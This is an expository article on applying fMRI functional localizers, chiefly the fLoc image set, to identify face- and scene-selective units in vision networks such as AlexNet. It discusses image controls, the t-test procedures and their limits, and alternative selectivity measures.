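# Finding face-selective and scene-selective units in vision networks with fMRI localizer images

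## Functional localizers and the units of a vision network

A functional localizer is a short experiment that finds the parts of a brain, or of an artificial neural network, that respond more to one category of image than to others. Neuroscientists developed the method for brain imaging. They show a volunteer in a scanner pictures of faces, houses, tools and other things, and compare the responses to each category. They have used it to map areas of the human visual cortex that respond most to faces, scenes, bodies or written words. Since about 2020, researchers have run the same kind of experiment on vision networks, which are programs that classify and compare photographs, and have reported "face-selective" and "scene-selective" units inside them. "Selective" here means only that a unit passes a stated test of responding more to one category than to the others. Whether such a unit has anything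 to do with the concept of a face is a separate question, and it is hard to answer largely because the method was developed for brain imaging.

### Voxels and the first face and scene areas

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures neural activity indirectly, through changes in blood oxygen. When neurons in a patch of cortex become more active, oxygen-rich blood flows in over the next few seconds. Blood with oxygen and blood without it have different magnetic properties, so the scanner's signal changes slightly. The scanner divides the tissue into a grid of small blocks called voxels, typically two or three millimeters on a side, and records one number per voxel every second or two. Each number is a coarse summary, since a single voxel contains hundreds of thousands of neurons, as Saxe, Brett and Kanwisher (2006) estimate in *Divide and conquer*, a defense of localizers.

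One such number means little by itself, so researchers use contrasts. They subtract a voxel's response to one kind of image from its response to another and ask whether the difference exceeds what noise would produce. In *The fusiform face area*, Kanwisher, McDermott and Chun (1997) scanned 15 people. In 12 of them, an area of the fusiform gyrus, a ridge on the underside of the brain, was significantly more active for faces than for common objects. They called it the fusiform face area, or FFA. According to BrainFacts' *Science in Progress*, the pictures were grayscale, the non-faces included houses, telephones and animals, and the team repeatedly ran the five-minute scan and saw the peaks in the same voxels each time. The result fitted older work on monkeys, in which Charles Gross and others had recorded from single cells that responded specially to hands or faces.

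The regions a contrast identifies depend on the comparison images. McCarthy and colleagues (1997), in *Face-Specific Processing in the Human Fusiform Gyrus*, inserted faces into a changing montage of pictures. Among meaningless non-objects, the faces activated the fusiform gyrus in both halves of the brain. Among everyday objects, they activated only a small region on the right. "Responds to faces" is therefore always short for "responds more to faces than to the comparison images".

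In 1998 Russell Epstein and Nancy Kanwisher applied the same logic to scenes. They found that a piece of the parahippocampal cortex became very active when people looked at photographs of indoor or outdoor scenes, but not when they looked at faces or objects. A grassy field activated it as well as a furnished room did. They named the region, which MIT News' *Area of brain found to play role in perception of surroundings* describes as about the size of a sugar cube, the parahippocampal place area, or PPA. After using this first contrast to fix which voxels counted as the PPA, they showed people furnished rooms, the same rooms emptied, and the furniture by itself, an approach Saxe and colleagues hold up as a model of the method. The empty rooms activated the region as strongly as the furnished ones, and more than twice as strongly as the furniture alone. This second experiment was needed to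 show that the region responded to scenes because of their spatial layout, not the objects they usually contain.

### Why labs localize in each person

In a typical study, every participant completes two experiments, the localizer and the main task. *Functional localization in fMRI studies of language*, a guide by MIT's EvLab, recommends 10 to 12 blocks of images per condition, each usually lasting 16 to 24 seconds, spread over at least two scanning runs. Researchers can then use one part of the data to define the region and another to measure its response.

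The older alternative was to stretch every brain to fit a standard template and average across people. But functional areas fall at different template coordinates in different people, and this is true even of the primary visual cortex, which follows the same fold in everybody. When Saxe and colleagues defined the FFA from group data, the region included neighboring tissue, and it responded less to faces and more to everything else than when they defined it person by person. EvLab adds that the FFA often doesn't appear in group averages at all, even though it appears robustly in individual brains.

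The defenders also had statistical reasons. Searching through tens of thousands of voxels involves tens of thousands of tests, and a correction strict enough to keep out false positives can hide small real effects. Testing a handful of regions chosen in advance avoids most of that problem. Of 1,705 articles in one database that reported P values for brain locations, 49% gave only uncorrected ones. Saxe and colleagues were even more critical of a practice they called "voxel-sniffing", in which a researcher looks near the expected location for the voxel that shows the predicted effect most strongly, then presents that voxel's effect as the finding. Any noise that helped the voxel get selected also inflates the reported effect. Selecting voxels with one set of data and measuring their effects with another keeps the selection noise out of the measurement.

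### The dispute of 2006

Saxe and colleagues were responding to *A critique of functional localisers* (Friston, Rotshtein and colleagues, 2006), which argued that a localizer is usually one part of a factorial design that would have been better run whole. A factorial design crosses every level of one factor with every level of another. For example, it might show both faces and houses during both an easy task and a hard one. Such a design measures the effect of the image, the effect of the task, and the interaction between them. A lab that runs its faces-versus-objects scan separately, under a different task from the main experiment, can't measure the interaction. *Commentary on: Divide and conquer* (Friston and Henson, 2006) gives the example of an FFA localizer that people view while doing a memory task. That localizer may engage different functions from the main experiment, and the lab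 then can't separate a region's response to faces from its response to faces during that task.

They accepted that brains differ and did not object to analyzing each person separately. They proposed building the localizing contrast into the main experiment, using it to narrow the search, and then testing the effects of interest at each voxel in the narrowed area instead of averaging across them. They argued that the severity of the statistical correction depends only on how much of the brain is searched, so a small search gives the same advantage without a separate localizer. They called the claim to the contrary "nonsense". They also argued that an average describes a region properly only if all its voxels respond alike, and that studying one region cannot show that a response is specific to it, since unexamined regions may respond the same way. They thought people had already made this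 mistake with the FFA. The standard contrast also finds face-selective areas in occipital and superior temporal cortex, yet non-experts typically say that the brain processes faces in the FFA.

Saxe and colleagues replied to the complaint about averaging that whether a region is uniform is a question for experiments, and that users of localizers were running those experiments. They added that labs worried about missing something can combine several regions with a whole-brain analysis, and that extra conditions use up scanning time needed for the critical ones. They also objected that, in a factorial design without separate data, the size of the localizing effect is estimated from the same data used to select the voxels. Friston and Henson found this last objection baffling, since no sensible person would use an effect to narrow the search for that same effect, and the other effects in a balanced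 design are independent of the localizing effect.

Both are right, for different questions. A factorial design is safe for measuring how attention changes the response of face-selective voxels, but measuring how face-selective the voxels are requires fresh data. The distinction matters more for networks than it did for brains, because selectivity itself is usually the main result of a network study.

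The two camps also differed about names. Saxe and colleagues accepted that a functional name can mislead and advised that "a name is a tool, not a conclusion". Friston and Henson suspected that regions defined by localizers would fall out of use within years, replaced by finer imaging and by methods that analyze patterns across many voxels. This has not happened. The Natural Scenes Dataset, a large fMRI collection from the 2020s, used a localizer to define its category-selective regions, and *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* (Prince, Alvarez and Konkle, 2024) used the same localizer images on an artificial network.

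### What one unit computes

A vision network receives an image as a grid of numbers, three per pixel for red, green and blue. It passes these numbers through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from those of the layer before. A convolutional layer does this with filters, which are small grids of weights. The network places a filter over one patch of the input, multiplies each weight by the number beneath it, and adds up the products and a constant. It then moves the filter along and repeats the calculation with the same weights until it has covered the whole input.

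Most networks follow this sum with a step called ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces every negative result with zero. With inputs x, weights w and constant b, the response r is

r = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b).

A sum of 2.3 stays 2.3, and a sum of −1.7 becomes 0. Prince and colleagues treated the numbers before and after this step as separate stages and ran the localizer on both.

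A unit is one filter applied at one position, and its response to an image is the single number the filter outputs there. AlexNet, a 2012 network used in most of this research, has 256 filters in its fifth convolutional layer, each applied at 13 × 13 positions, for a total of 43,264 units. The 169 units that share a filter perform the same calculation on different parts of the image. If the network is shown a hundred images, each unit produces a hundred responses, and these responses are the only data the localizer uses.

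Between some layers the network also pools, keeping only the largest value in each small neighborhood. As a result, units in later layers draw on increasingly large areas of the image. AlexNet ends with two "fully connected" layers, in which every unit draws on the whole image, and a last layer with one output per class. Raman and Hosoya (2020), in *Convolutional neural networks explain tuning properties of anterior, but not middle, face-processing areas*, point out that the repeated filters resemble simple cells in the primary visual cortex and that ReLU resembles the threshold below which a neuron does not fire. They also raise the possibility that some units in the early layers, which are simple detectors of local features, pass a test for face selectivity only because face photographs have particular statistics, such as strong contrast around the eyes.

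The weights start out random, and training adjusts them. In supervised training, each image comes with a label. The network guesses the label, and an algorithm measures the error and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. This repeats over many images, usually from ImageNet, which has about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2021) observe in *An ecologically motivated image dataset for deep learning yields better models of human vision* that these include 120 dog breeds but no category for people.

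Self-supervised training uses no labels. Prince and colleagues used a version called Barlow Twins, which makes two altered copies of each photograph, for instance by cropping or recoloring it. It then adjusts the network's weights so that both copies produce nearly the same output, while keeping the output's numbers as independent of one another as possible. Any face-selective unit that appears in such a network developed without labels, though the photographs include plenty of people.

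### From the scanner to the network

Some of the objections raised against localizers in 2006 do not apply to networks. Researchers can read every unit in every layer, so they will not miss a selective response because they left part of the network unscanned. They also do not need to average over a region. A standard network's response depends only on the image, not on a task or mood during the test.

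A network unit's response has no measurement noise. The same image gives the same number every time, whereas a voxel's response varies with the scanner and with the volunteer's pulse and attention. Any variation in a unit's responses to fifty faces therefore comes from differences among the faces, and a statistical test on the unit assesses whether its preference would hold for other pictures of the same kinds. A risk similar to that of voxel-sniffing remains, because a unit can be selected by chance if the particular images used happen to favor it.

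The largest advantage of studying a network rather than a brain is in testing cause and effect. Neuroscientists depend on patients with brain damage, or on magnetic and electrical stimulation, to learn what a brain region contributes. In a network, they can set the output of any units to zero and run the network again.

One old reason for localizing individually still applies, because two networks that start from different random weights end up with different units in the same position. Unit 500 in one network does not correspond to unit 500 in the other. Mehrer and colleagues trained ten copies of each network on each set of images to account for these differences. As an object of measurement, a unit is closer to a single neuron than to a voxel, which pools a vast number of cells, and the early network studies took their rules from researchers who record single neurons.

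Raman and Hosoya adapted their procedure from experiments on macaques. They showed each network 50 frontal faces and 50 other objects, and counted a unit as face-selective if its average response to the faces was at least about twice as strong. Mehrer and colleagues still used the term "in silico electrophysiology", but replaced the ratio with a significance test comparing responses to 50 faces and 50 places. They controlled the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the units declared selective, across the whole network. Prince and colleagues made the procedure more like an fMRI localizer by using an image set from fMRI experiments, with t-tests to separate faces, bodies, scenes and words, and the same kind of correction for false positives. The switch from a ratio to a significance test changed what "selective" means, because a unit can pass a significance test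 with a small difference in response if that difference is consistent. Prince and colleagues also tried the two-to-one ratio as a check. It was stricter than the t-test in some layers and more lenient in others, but the units chosen by the two methods had very similar average responses to a new set of images.

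## The localizer images

Prince and colleagues used an fMRI image set called fLoc, short for functional localizer. Stigliani, Weiner and Grill-Spector published it in 2015 with a study of how quickly the visual cortex can process different kinds of image, and it has become the set researchers most often use on networks. Its grayscale pictures fall into five categories, each with two subcategories of 144 pictures.

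| Category | Subcategories |
|---|---|
| Faces | adults; children |
| Bodies | whole bodies with the head cropped off; single arms, legs, hands and feet |
| Places | houses from the outside; corridors from the inside |
| Objects | cars; string instruments |
| Characters | pronounceable made-up words; uncommon strings of digits |

That makes 288 pictures per category and 1,440 in all. In the scanner, a volunteer usually watches 12 pictures of one category in six seconds, then 12 of another, and so on for four minutes. To keep volunteers alert, some labs occasionally insert a picture of only a cloudy texture, as *Active vision is linked to category selectivity in the individual brain* did. Network studies add 144 of these "scrambled" pictures as a sixth category for comparison, so a face-selective unit must also respond more to faces than to texture with nothing recognizable in it.

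The subcategories are deliberately narrow. Every corridor has a floor, walls and a ceiling, and every car has wheels and windows, so the images in each category share the same few parts in different configurations. If the object images had shown a mix of hammers, sofas and kites, the faces would have been more uniform than the objects as well as different in kind. The drawback is that the only objects in fLoc are cars and string instruments.

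### Color and brightness

Removing color is the simplest control. A unit that responds to pinks and browns would respond to most color portraits, so it would be classified as face-selective even if it were insensitive to the shape of a face.

Brightness is harder to control. A first-layer unit with mostly positive weights responds more strongly to a lighter patch, whatever the patch shows. If the portraits in a set were lighter than the houses, that alone could make the unit look "face-selective". The makers of fLoc addressed this with SHINE, a free toolbox that Willenbockel, Sadr and colleagues (2010) describe in *Controlling low-level image properties*. SHINE is standard in vision science. In *The SHINIER the Better*, Salvas-Hébert, Dupuis-Roy and colleagues count more than 1,350 citations and present a successor written in Python.

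SHINE's milder option equates the mean of the gray values (the picture's luminance) and their standard deviation (its contrast). For a picture with gray values X, mean m and standard deviation s, the new values are

E = M + S × (X − m) / s,

where M and S are normally the averages of the means and standard deviations across the whole set.

Two pictures can match on both numbers and still differ, for instance because one has a few very bright highlights. Exact histogram matching removes that difference too. A histogram gives the number of pixels at each gray level. SHINE sorts a picture's pixels and a target set of values from darkest to lightest, then replaces each pixel's value with the target value at the same rank. For example, if a picture has four pixels with values 10, 50, 50 and 200, and the target values are 20, 60, 100 and 140, the 10 becomes 20 and the 200 becomes 140. SHINE assigns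 60 and 100 to the two 50s at random, which adds some noise. Afterward, all the pictures contain the same pixel values in different arrangements.

The fLoc images are matched in both mean luminance and histograms, so a unit can't appear face-selective just because faces are lighter overall. But the match applies to whole images, and most convolutional units receive input from only part of an image. Willenbockel and colleagues describe a related problem with a light object and a dark object on the same mid-gray background. Equating the two images as wholes darkens the background behind the light object, so the background alone shows which object is present. A unit near the edge of the frame could then distinguish the images without receiving any pixels from either object. SHINE can avoid this by processing the object and the background separately.

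### Phase scrambling

The background of each fLoc picture is a phase-scrambled version of another picture, which the makers drew at random from the whole set. Phase scrambling relies on the fact that any image is a sum of gratings, which are patterns of smoothly alternating light and dark bars:

I(x, y) = Σ Aₖ cos(2π(uₖx + vₖy) + φₖ).

For each grating k, uₖ and vₖ set the width and orientation of the bars. The amplitude Aₖ sets how strongly light and dark differ, and the phase φₖ sets where the bars are. Scrambling keeps every amplitude and replaces the phases with random ones.

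An edge appears in a picture where many gratings line up, with their light bars on one side and their dark bars on the other. Randomizing the phases breaks this alignment, and the edge disappears. The resulting image has as much coarse and fine detail as the original, in the same orientations, but no contours or recognizable content. *Differences in selectivity to natural images in early visual areas (V1–V3)* describes scrambling as preserving frequencies and orientations but losing the particular combinations of image properties that distinguish a category.

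These backgrounds remove the link between objects and their surroundings found in ordinary photographs, where faces appear with collars and living rooms, and cars appear with roads. The texture behind an fLoc face is as likely to come from a corridor as from a violin, so it is unrelated to the category of the item in front. It also fills the rest of the frame with detail in every category, so no category stands out for having an empty background.

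Scrambled texture can still carry information about the category of the original picture. Coggan, Baker and Andrews (2016), in *The Role of Visual and Semantic Properties in the Emergence of Category-Specific...*, showed 20 people scrambled pictures of faces, bottles and houses while recording electrical activity from the scalp. The participants saw the scrambled versions before the originals, so they did not know the categories. The three kinds of texture still evoked different patterns of activity from about 100 to 300 milliseconds after they appeared. When the researchers instead scrambled each square of an 8 × 8 grid separately, which roughly preserves the item's location, the differences lasted from about 80 to 400 or 500 milliseconds.

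A network unit might likewise respond to the amplitudes typical of face pictures without being sensitive to how the parts of a face fit together. The scrambled pictures in fLoc test this only weakly because they aren't separated by category. Comparing scrambled faces with scrambled houses would test it directly. Yan, Tung and colleagues (2024) used images of this type to study infants in *The emergence of visual category representations in infants' brains*. Their measurements are somewhat reassuring, because the mix of coarse and fine detail was similar across faces, limbs, corridors, characters and cars.

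### What the controls leave in

Yan and colleagues also measured how closely the pictures within each category resemble one another, pixel by pixel. This similarity did differ between categories, in every pairing except corridors and cars, so choosing subcategories with common parts reduced the problem without removing it. The differences matter because similar pictures tend to produce similar responses in a unit, so a smaller difference in response can pass a significance test for the more uniform category.

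Items also differ in outline. Their position and size vary in fLoc, but a face is roughly an oval, a limb is long and thin, and a string of letters is wide and low. Some categories therefore cover a given unit's part of the frame more often than others. Size can matter a good deal. In *Self-supervised learning yields representational signatures of category-selective cortex*, Janini and Cichy (2026) shrank the contents of pictures to a third of their width and height and left the rest plain gray. In five of their eight networks, this changed the average response of scene-selective units more than the difference between scenes and objects did. They suspect that the gray surround is partly responsible.

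Curvature is harder to separate from category. Faces and headless bodies have rounded contours, whereas houses and corridors consist mostly of straight lines and corners. A unit that detects corners could therefore be mistaken for a scene-selective one, and fLoc has no beaches or hillsides that would reveal the error. The string instruments give some protection against mistaking a curve detector for a face-selective unit, since violins are curved too, but they make up only half of the object category. Janini and Cichy found that face-selective units respond more strongly to curved textures and scene-selective units to straight-edged ones.

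The most serious limit of fLoc for naming units is that it leaves out most of the visible world. It has no categories for animals, food, plants, tools or furniture. The Natural Scenes Dataset relied on fLoc, so it came without a food region, and *Brain Mapping with Dense Features* (2024) had to take one from separate work by Jain and colleagues. Some fMRI localizers are broader. The one in *Direct comparison of contralateral bias and face/scene selectivity in human occipitotemporal cortex* has 240 color pictures per category. A third of its scenes are natural landscapes, and half of its objects are natural things such as fruit, nuts, rocks, logs and flowers.

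A unit might have an average response of 6 to faces, 3 to bodies, 2 to objects, and 1 to places, characters and scrambled pictures. If its responses are consistent enough, it passes the test against every other category. But if its average response to a few hundred dog heads is 9, "face-selective" is a poor description of it, even though the localizer correctly showed that it responded more to faces than to anything else in the set. This example is plausible because filters that respond to two dark eyes above a dark nose are useful in a network trained on ImageNet's many dog breeds, and a human face has much the same layout.

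Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026), in *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity...*, point out that infinitely many response profiles satisfy the usual definition of face selectivity. A unit that responds only to faces satisfies it, and so does one that responds to nearly everything but slightly more to faces. Their results suggest that the dog problem is not typical, because the face-selective units in their networks, averaged together, separated human faces from animal faces more sharply than the FFA does. An average can still hide individual units that prefer dogs, though, and finding out required pictures from outside fLoc.

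### From picture to network input

Networks generally need input in a particular size and format, so each picture must be prepared first. Dipani and Ratan Murty, who tested 35 trained networks, padded oblong pictures with black strips to make them square, so that resizing would not distort them. They then applied each network's standard preprocessing. For many ImageNet networks, this means shrinking the picture to 256 pixels on its shorter side, cropping it to the central 224 × 224 pixels, and rescaling the pixel values. Cropping a square picture this way removes nearly a quarter of its area.

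The rescaling, or normalization, subtracts each color channel's average across ImageNet and divides by that channel's standard deviation. On a scale from 0 to 1, the usual averages are 0.485 for red, 0.456 for green and 0.406 for blue, and the standard deviations are 0.229, 0.224 and 0.225. A grayscale picture has one value per pixel, which the software copies into all three channels. A mid-gray pixel with the value 0.5 enters the network as 0.07, 0.20 and 0.42, which is slightly blue relative to the average photograph. The black strips enter as roughly −2.1, −2.0 and −1.8, the lowest values possible, with a hard edge where the picture begins.

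Grayscale input is unusual for a network trained on color photographs. Some filters compare color channels, for example with positive weights on red and negative weights on green, and these contributions nearly cancel in a gray picture. A unit that depends on skin color might respond strongly to faces in color photographs and still fail the fLoc test. This is less of a worry for self-supervised networks like the ones Janini and Cichy tested, because some of the altered image copies they train on are grayscale.

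Neither kind of training includes pictures like a cut-out violin on a scrambled image of a corridor. In photographs, things usually appear in settings that suit them, and a unit's response may depend on the setting as well as the thing. Cut-outs are useful because they separate a face from the collar and living room that might appear with it. But they are unlike the pictures the network was trained on, so a unit's preferences among them may not match its preferences among ordinary photographs.

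### Other image sets

As a safeguard, Prince and colleagues repeated the measurement with 400 new pictures, a "color probe set" with 80 for each of fLoc's five categories. The set includes many kinds of objects instead of only cars and string instruments, and its faces, objects and scenes are cut out and placed on a white background. If a unit keeps its preference on this set, the preference is not due to fLoc's lack of color, its scrambled backgrounds or some peculiarity of cars and string instruments.

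However, white backgrounds make a picture's mean brightness depend on the size of the item, a problem that fLoc was designed to remove. If an item with an average gray value of 0.4 covers 30% of a white frame, the mean brightness is 0.82. If the same item covers 60%, the mean falls to 0.64. Categories that tend to fill more of the frame are therefore darker overall unless the brightness is corrected. The color set works best as a second test for units that have already passed the fLoc test, because the two sets have different weaknesses.

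Janini and Cichy collected their own set of 300 pictures each of faces, scenes, objects and bodies. They used half of each category for the initial selection of units and the other half for later experiments. The scenes include indoor and outdoor places of different sizes. The objects come from THINGS, a large database of object photographs, and the researchers kept only views without a clear scene around the object. The faces come from a collection of Flickr portraits. To vary the position of the faces, they scaled them to between 49% and 100% of the picture's area and placed them at random on plain gray. They located the FFA and PPA in 32 volunteers with the same pictures they used to select units.

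The set is much more varied than fLoc but less tightly controlled. It has no characters or scrambled pictures, and the selection step compared only faces, objects and scenes. The gray surround is also a possible confound because it appears with the faces but not the scenes, so a unit that responds to blank gray areas could be wrongly selected as face-selective. To guard against such errors, Janini and Cichy checked the selected units on both the color probe set and fLoc. Every category in fLoc has the same kind of background, so a preference for blank gray would not make a unit appear face-selective there.

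Dipani and Ratan Murty took their alternative images from a localizer made of color videos of faces, bodies, scenes, objects and scrambled objects. They extracted five evenly spaced frames from each clip and used the same number of images as fLoc, 288 per category and 144 scrambled. Each set of 288 frames came from about 58 clips, and frames from the same clip look alike, so the set is less varied than 288 separate photographs. The videos differ from fLoc in color and setting, and their frames gave a very different set of units in the same network layers.

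## The one-versus-each-category t-test

fLoc and its scrambled pictures give every unit a list of 1,584 responses. To decide from that list whether a unit is selective, Prince and colleagues used a rule that several later groups have adopted with small changes. They applied it to one layer at a time:

1. Show the network all the pictures and record each unit's response to each picture.
2. For each unit, run a two-sample t-test on its responses to the 288 faces and its responses to the 288 bodies. Do the same for faces against scenes, objects, words and scrambled pictures.
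3. For each of these five comparisons, set a threshold that controls the false discovery rate, and list the units that respond significantly more to faces.
4. Label a unit face-selective if it appears on all five lists.
5. Start again with scenes in place of faces, then with bodies and with words.

AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer has 43,264 units, so comparing faces with each of the five other categories takes 216,320 tests for faces alone. Each unit's label depends on its weakest comparison. A unit with t-values of 20 against four categories and 1 against the fifth fails, as does a unit with no preference.

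### What the t-value measures

Call faces group 1 and the comparison category group 2. With mean responses m₁ and m₂, standard deviations s₁ and s₂, and n₁ and n₂ pictures, the two-sample t-value is

t = (m₁ − m₂) / (s √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)),

where s is the common standard deviation of the two groups:

s² = ((n₁ − 1)s₁² + (n₂ − 1)s₂²) / (n₁ + n₂ − 2).

The denominator of t, the standard error, estimates how much the difference between the means would vary if researchers repeated the test with new pictures of the same kinds. To convert t to a p-value, they also need the degrees of freedom, n₁ + n₂ − 2. This is 574 when they compare two categories of 288 pictures each, and 430 when they compare 288 faces with the 144 scrambled pictures. Both values are large enough that a t of about 1.96 gives a two-sided p of 0.05.

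The effect size, d = (m₁ − m₂)/s, is easier to interpret than t. When comparing 288 pictures with 288, t is 12 times d, and against the scrambled pictures it is about 9.8 times d. With 288 pictures on each side, a t of 2 therefore corresponds to a difference of only a sixth of a standard deviation. If the responses follow a bell curve, a random face produces a larger response than a random body about 55% of the time at that difference. Dipani and Ratan Murty used the same one-versus-each rule but required a t above 7 in every comparison, which corresponds to a d of at least 0.58 and raises that percentage to about 66%. In the main network of Prince and colleagues, the face-selective units had an average t of 9.29, or a d of about 0.77 with 288 pictures on each side.

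Since t grows with the square root of the number of pictures and d does not, a large enough image set will make almost any difference significant. The test can also miss units that respond strongly but rarely. Suppose a unit gives a response of 10 to three of the 288 faces and 0 to every other picture. Its t against a category of 288 pictures is only about 1.7. For units like this, t is roughly the square root of the number of faces that activate them, so passing a threshold of 7 takes about 49 faces. A unit that responds only to bearded faces could therefore fail the test.

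Prince and colleagues call the test two-sample in their paper but paired in a caption they wrote for their institute's blog. "Two-sample" is correct, and "paired" was probably a slip for "pairwise", since the procedure compares categories two at a time. A paired test works on differences within natural pairs, such as a patient's blood pressure before and after taking a drug. No face in fLoc corresponds to a particular body, and 288 faces can't be matched one to one with 144 scrambled pictures. Pairing the faces and bodies by file order would cut the degrees of freedom from 574 to 287 and make the result depend on the order of the files. Dipani and Ratan Murty, working with the same images, report a p of 0.00282 for a t of 3, which is the value for 574 degrees of freedom.

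### Pooled and separate comparisons

Brain researchers often use a single pooled contrast instead. St-Laurent, Pinsard and colleagues (2025), in *CNeuroMod-THINGS, a densely-sampled fMRI dataset for visual neuroscience*, showed fLoc images to three people. They located the FFA by comparing faces with bodies, characters, places and objects combined, and the PPA by comparing places with the other four categories combined. They required a t above 3.72 (equivalent to p = 0.0001).

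Pooling the comparison categories makes sense in a scanner because fMRI responses are noisy and each run included six short blocks of pictures per category. With four times as many comparison blocks, the standard error of the difference shrinks by about a fifth. The researchers also used anatomy. They accepted only clusters of more than 20 voxels that overlapped a map of the region drawn from other people's brains, so a voxel that responded to faces but lay far from the usual place for the FFA would not have counted as part of it. Units in a standard network have no such map, so they can be identified only from the contrast. There is also no scanner noise to average out, and extra pictures take little compute.

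A unit might have a mean response of 1.0 to faces, 0.95 to bodies, 0.2 to scenes, 0.3 to objects, 0.1 to words and 0.05 to scrambled pictures, with a standard deviation of 0.5 within each category.

| Comparison | Difference in means | t |
|---|---|---|
| Faces against all 1,296 other pictures | 0.65 | 17.1 |
| Faces against bodies | 0.05 | 1.2 |
| Faces against scenes | 0.80 | 19.2 |
| Faces against objects | 0.70 | 16.8 |
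| Faces against words | 0.90 | 21.6 |
| Faces against scrambled pictures | 0.95 | 18.6 |

The other pictures have a combined mean of 0.35 and a standard deviation of about 0.60, which is larger than 0.5 because the categories differ from one another. The unit is strongly face-selective by the pooled contrast but fails the one-versus-each test, because chance could easily produce a t of 1.2. The pooled contrast is misleading because the weak responses to scenes, objects and words outweigh the strong response to bodies. Adding more pictures that evoke weak responses would raise the pooled t further, even though the unit would be the same.

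Separate comparisons also guarantee that no unit is both face-selective and scene-selective, because a face-selective unit must have a higher mean for faces than for scenes, and a scene-selective unit must have the reverse. Janini and Cichy note this about their own version, which required faces to beat only objects and scenes, with p < 0.001 for each comparison. Pooled contrasts don't guarantee this, since a unit with a mean of 1.0 for faces, 0.9 for scenes and 0 for everything else would pass the pooled test for both categories.

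The one-versus-each test still compares averages, and each fLoc category combines two subcategories. Suppose a unit's mean response is 1.0 to faces, 1.4 to cars and 0 to string instruments, again with a standard deviation of 0.5 for each kind of picture. Its mean response to the whole object category is 0.7, and the t for faces against objects is about 5, so the unit passes that comparison even though it responds more to cars than to faces. Testing faces against each subcategory separately would exclude this unit, but it would also halve the number of comparison pictures in each test and make the test less sensitive.

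### Units that respond to faces and bodies alike

The unit in the table gets no label. It isn't face-selective, because it doesn't respond reliably more to faces than to bodies, and it isn't body-selective either. The procedure therefore groups it with units that have no preference, although the unit separates people from everything else in the set very well.

van Dyck and Dobs (2025), in *Deep Neural Networks Provide Insights into Distinct and Shared Selectivity*, went looking for units like this. They used an AlexNet trained on ecoset, the image collection of Mehrer and colleagues, and applied the usual tests to the ReLU outputs in each layer. They then added a third label, "mixed-selective", for units that preferred faces to every category except bodies, and bodies to every category except faces. The unit in the table would qualify. Face-selective units were the most common, at up to about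 12% of a layer, while body-selective and mixed-selective units each reached about 2%.

They next tested what information each group carried by training linear classifiers, which predict a label from a weighted sum of responses. One task was to identify 100 people, with ten photographs of each, and the other was to distinguish six kinds of body part. Within a layer, every classifier used the same number of units, so that larger groups would have no advantage. In the middle and late layers, classifiers using face-selective or mixed-selective units identified people better than those using body-selective or non-selective units. In the middle layers, body-selective and mixed-selective units worked best for distinguishing body parts. The mixed-selective units, which the standard procedure discards, thus carried detailed information about both categories.

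The brain data supported the same conclusion. Van Dyck and Dobs used the three groups of units together to predict fMRI responses to photographs of people, then measured how much each group added to the prediction. Face-selective units added the most in face areas and body-selective units the most in body areas, while mixed units contributed about equally to both.

These results weaken any claim that the face-selective units are *the* face units of a network. Switching them off leaves the mixed units running, with enough information to help tell one person from another. The boundaries between the groups are also partly arbitrary. When van Dyck and Dobs measured the units again with 100 new pictures each of faces, bodies and objects, the units kept their selectivity but lay along a continuum from face preference to body preference. The number of pictures affects where the tests divide this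 continuum. The unit in the table has a d of 0.1 between faces and bodies, which gives a t of 1.2 with 288 pictures of each but would give 2.0 with 800. With enough additional pictures, the unit would move from "mixed" to "face-selective" without any change in its responses.

### Which numbers go into the test

The result of the t-test can depend on whether a unit's value is taken before or after ReLU. If a unit's weighted sum is close to −3 for faces and close to −5 for everything else, its t-value before ReLU is very large. After ReLU, its output is 0 for every picture, so there is no difference to test. ReLU can also create a preference. If the sum is −2 for half the faces, +2 for the other half, and about 0 for every object, both means are about 0 before ReLU. After ReLU, the mean is 1 for faces and still about 0 for objects.

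Prince and colleagues tested both but switched off units only at the ReLU stage. Janini and Cichy, like van Dyck and Dobs, tested only the ReLU outputs. These are the better choice for measuring what a unit contributes to the network, because they are all the next layer receives. ReLU sets negative values to zero, so a preference that exists entirely below zero can't affect later layers.

Researchers must also decide whether to test individual units or whole filters. Testing each position separately, as Prince and colleagues did, gives the finest measurement, but the number of selective units then depends on where objects appear in the images. A filter may detect faces well, but its units near the corners of the image will rarely receive a face as input and may fail the test. If 64 of AlexNet's 256 filters passed at 17 positions each, a quarter of the filters would be face-selective at some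 positions, but only 2.5% of the units would be face-selective.

To test a whole filter, researchers must reduce its outputs to one number per picture. They use the mean, the maximum or the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of the squared outputs), which weight a strong response at only a few positions very differently. For example, a filter with 169 positions might output 13 at one position and 0 everywhere else for a face, but 1 at every position for a corridor. The mean is then 0.08 for the face and 1 for the corridor, the maximum is 13 for the face and 1 for the corridor, and the L2 norm is 13 for both. The filter therefore responds more to the corridor by the mean, more to the face by the maximum, and equally to both by the L2 norm.

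### Other measures of selectivity

A t-test can establish that a unit responds reliably more to faces, but some researchers want to know whether it responds *much* more. The simplest such criterion is the 2:1 ratio:

m(faces) ≥ 2 × m(category), for every other category.

Ratios and t-values can rank units very differently. A unit with means of 10 for faces and 8 for objects and a standard deviation of 1 has a t of 24, but a ratio of only 1.25. A unit with means of 0.2 and 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 has a t of only 2.4, but a ratio of 2. Adding the same constant to all of a unit's responses changes the ratio but not t. Ratios also make little sense for negative numbers, so Prince and colleagues computed them only on ReLU outputs.

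The face selectivity index, or FSI, puts the same comparison on a scale that runs from −1 to 1 when the responses are positive:

FSI = (R(face) − R(object)) / (R(face) + R(object)).

Raman and Hosoya measured both responses relative to the unit's response to a blank image and called a unit face-selective if its FSI, (a − b)/(a + b) for face response a and object response b, was above 1/3. When both responses are positive, this is equivalent to the 2:1 rule, because (a − b)/(a + b) > 1/3 simplifies to a > 2b. Responses can fall below the blank-image baseline, so Raman and Hosoya set the index to 1 when only the face response was above it and to −1 when only the object response was. These rules don't cover a unit for which both responses are below the baseline. If its responses are −3 to faces and −1 to objects, the formula gives +0.5, although faces suppress the unit more than objects do.

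The measure d-prime, written d′, is close to the effect size d. It divides the difference between the means by a standard deviation that gives both groups equal weight:

d′ = (m₁ − m₂) / √((s₁² + s₂²)/2).

Unlike t, it does not grow with the number of pictures, so it suits comparisons between studies with image sets of different sizes.

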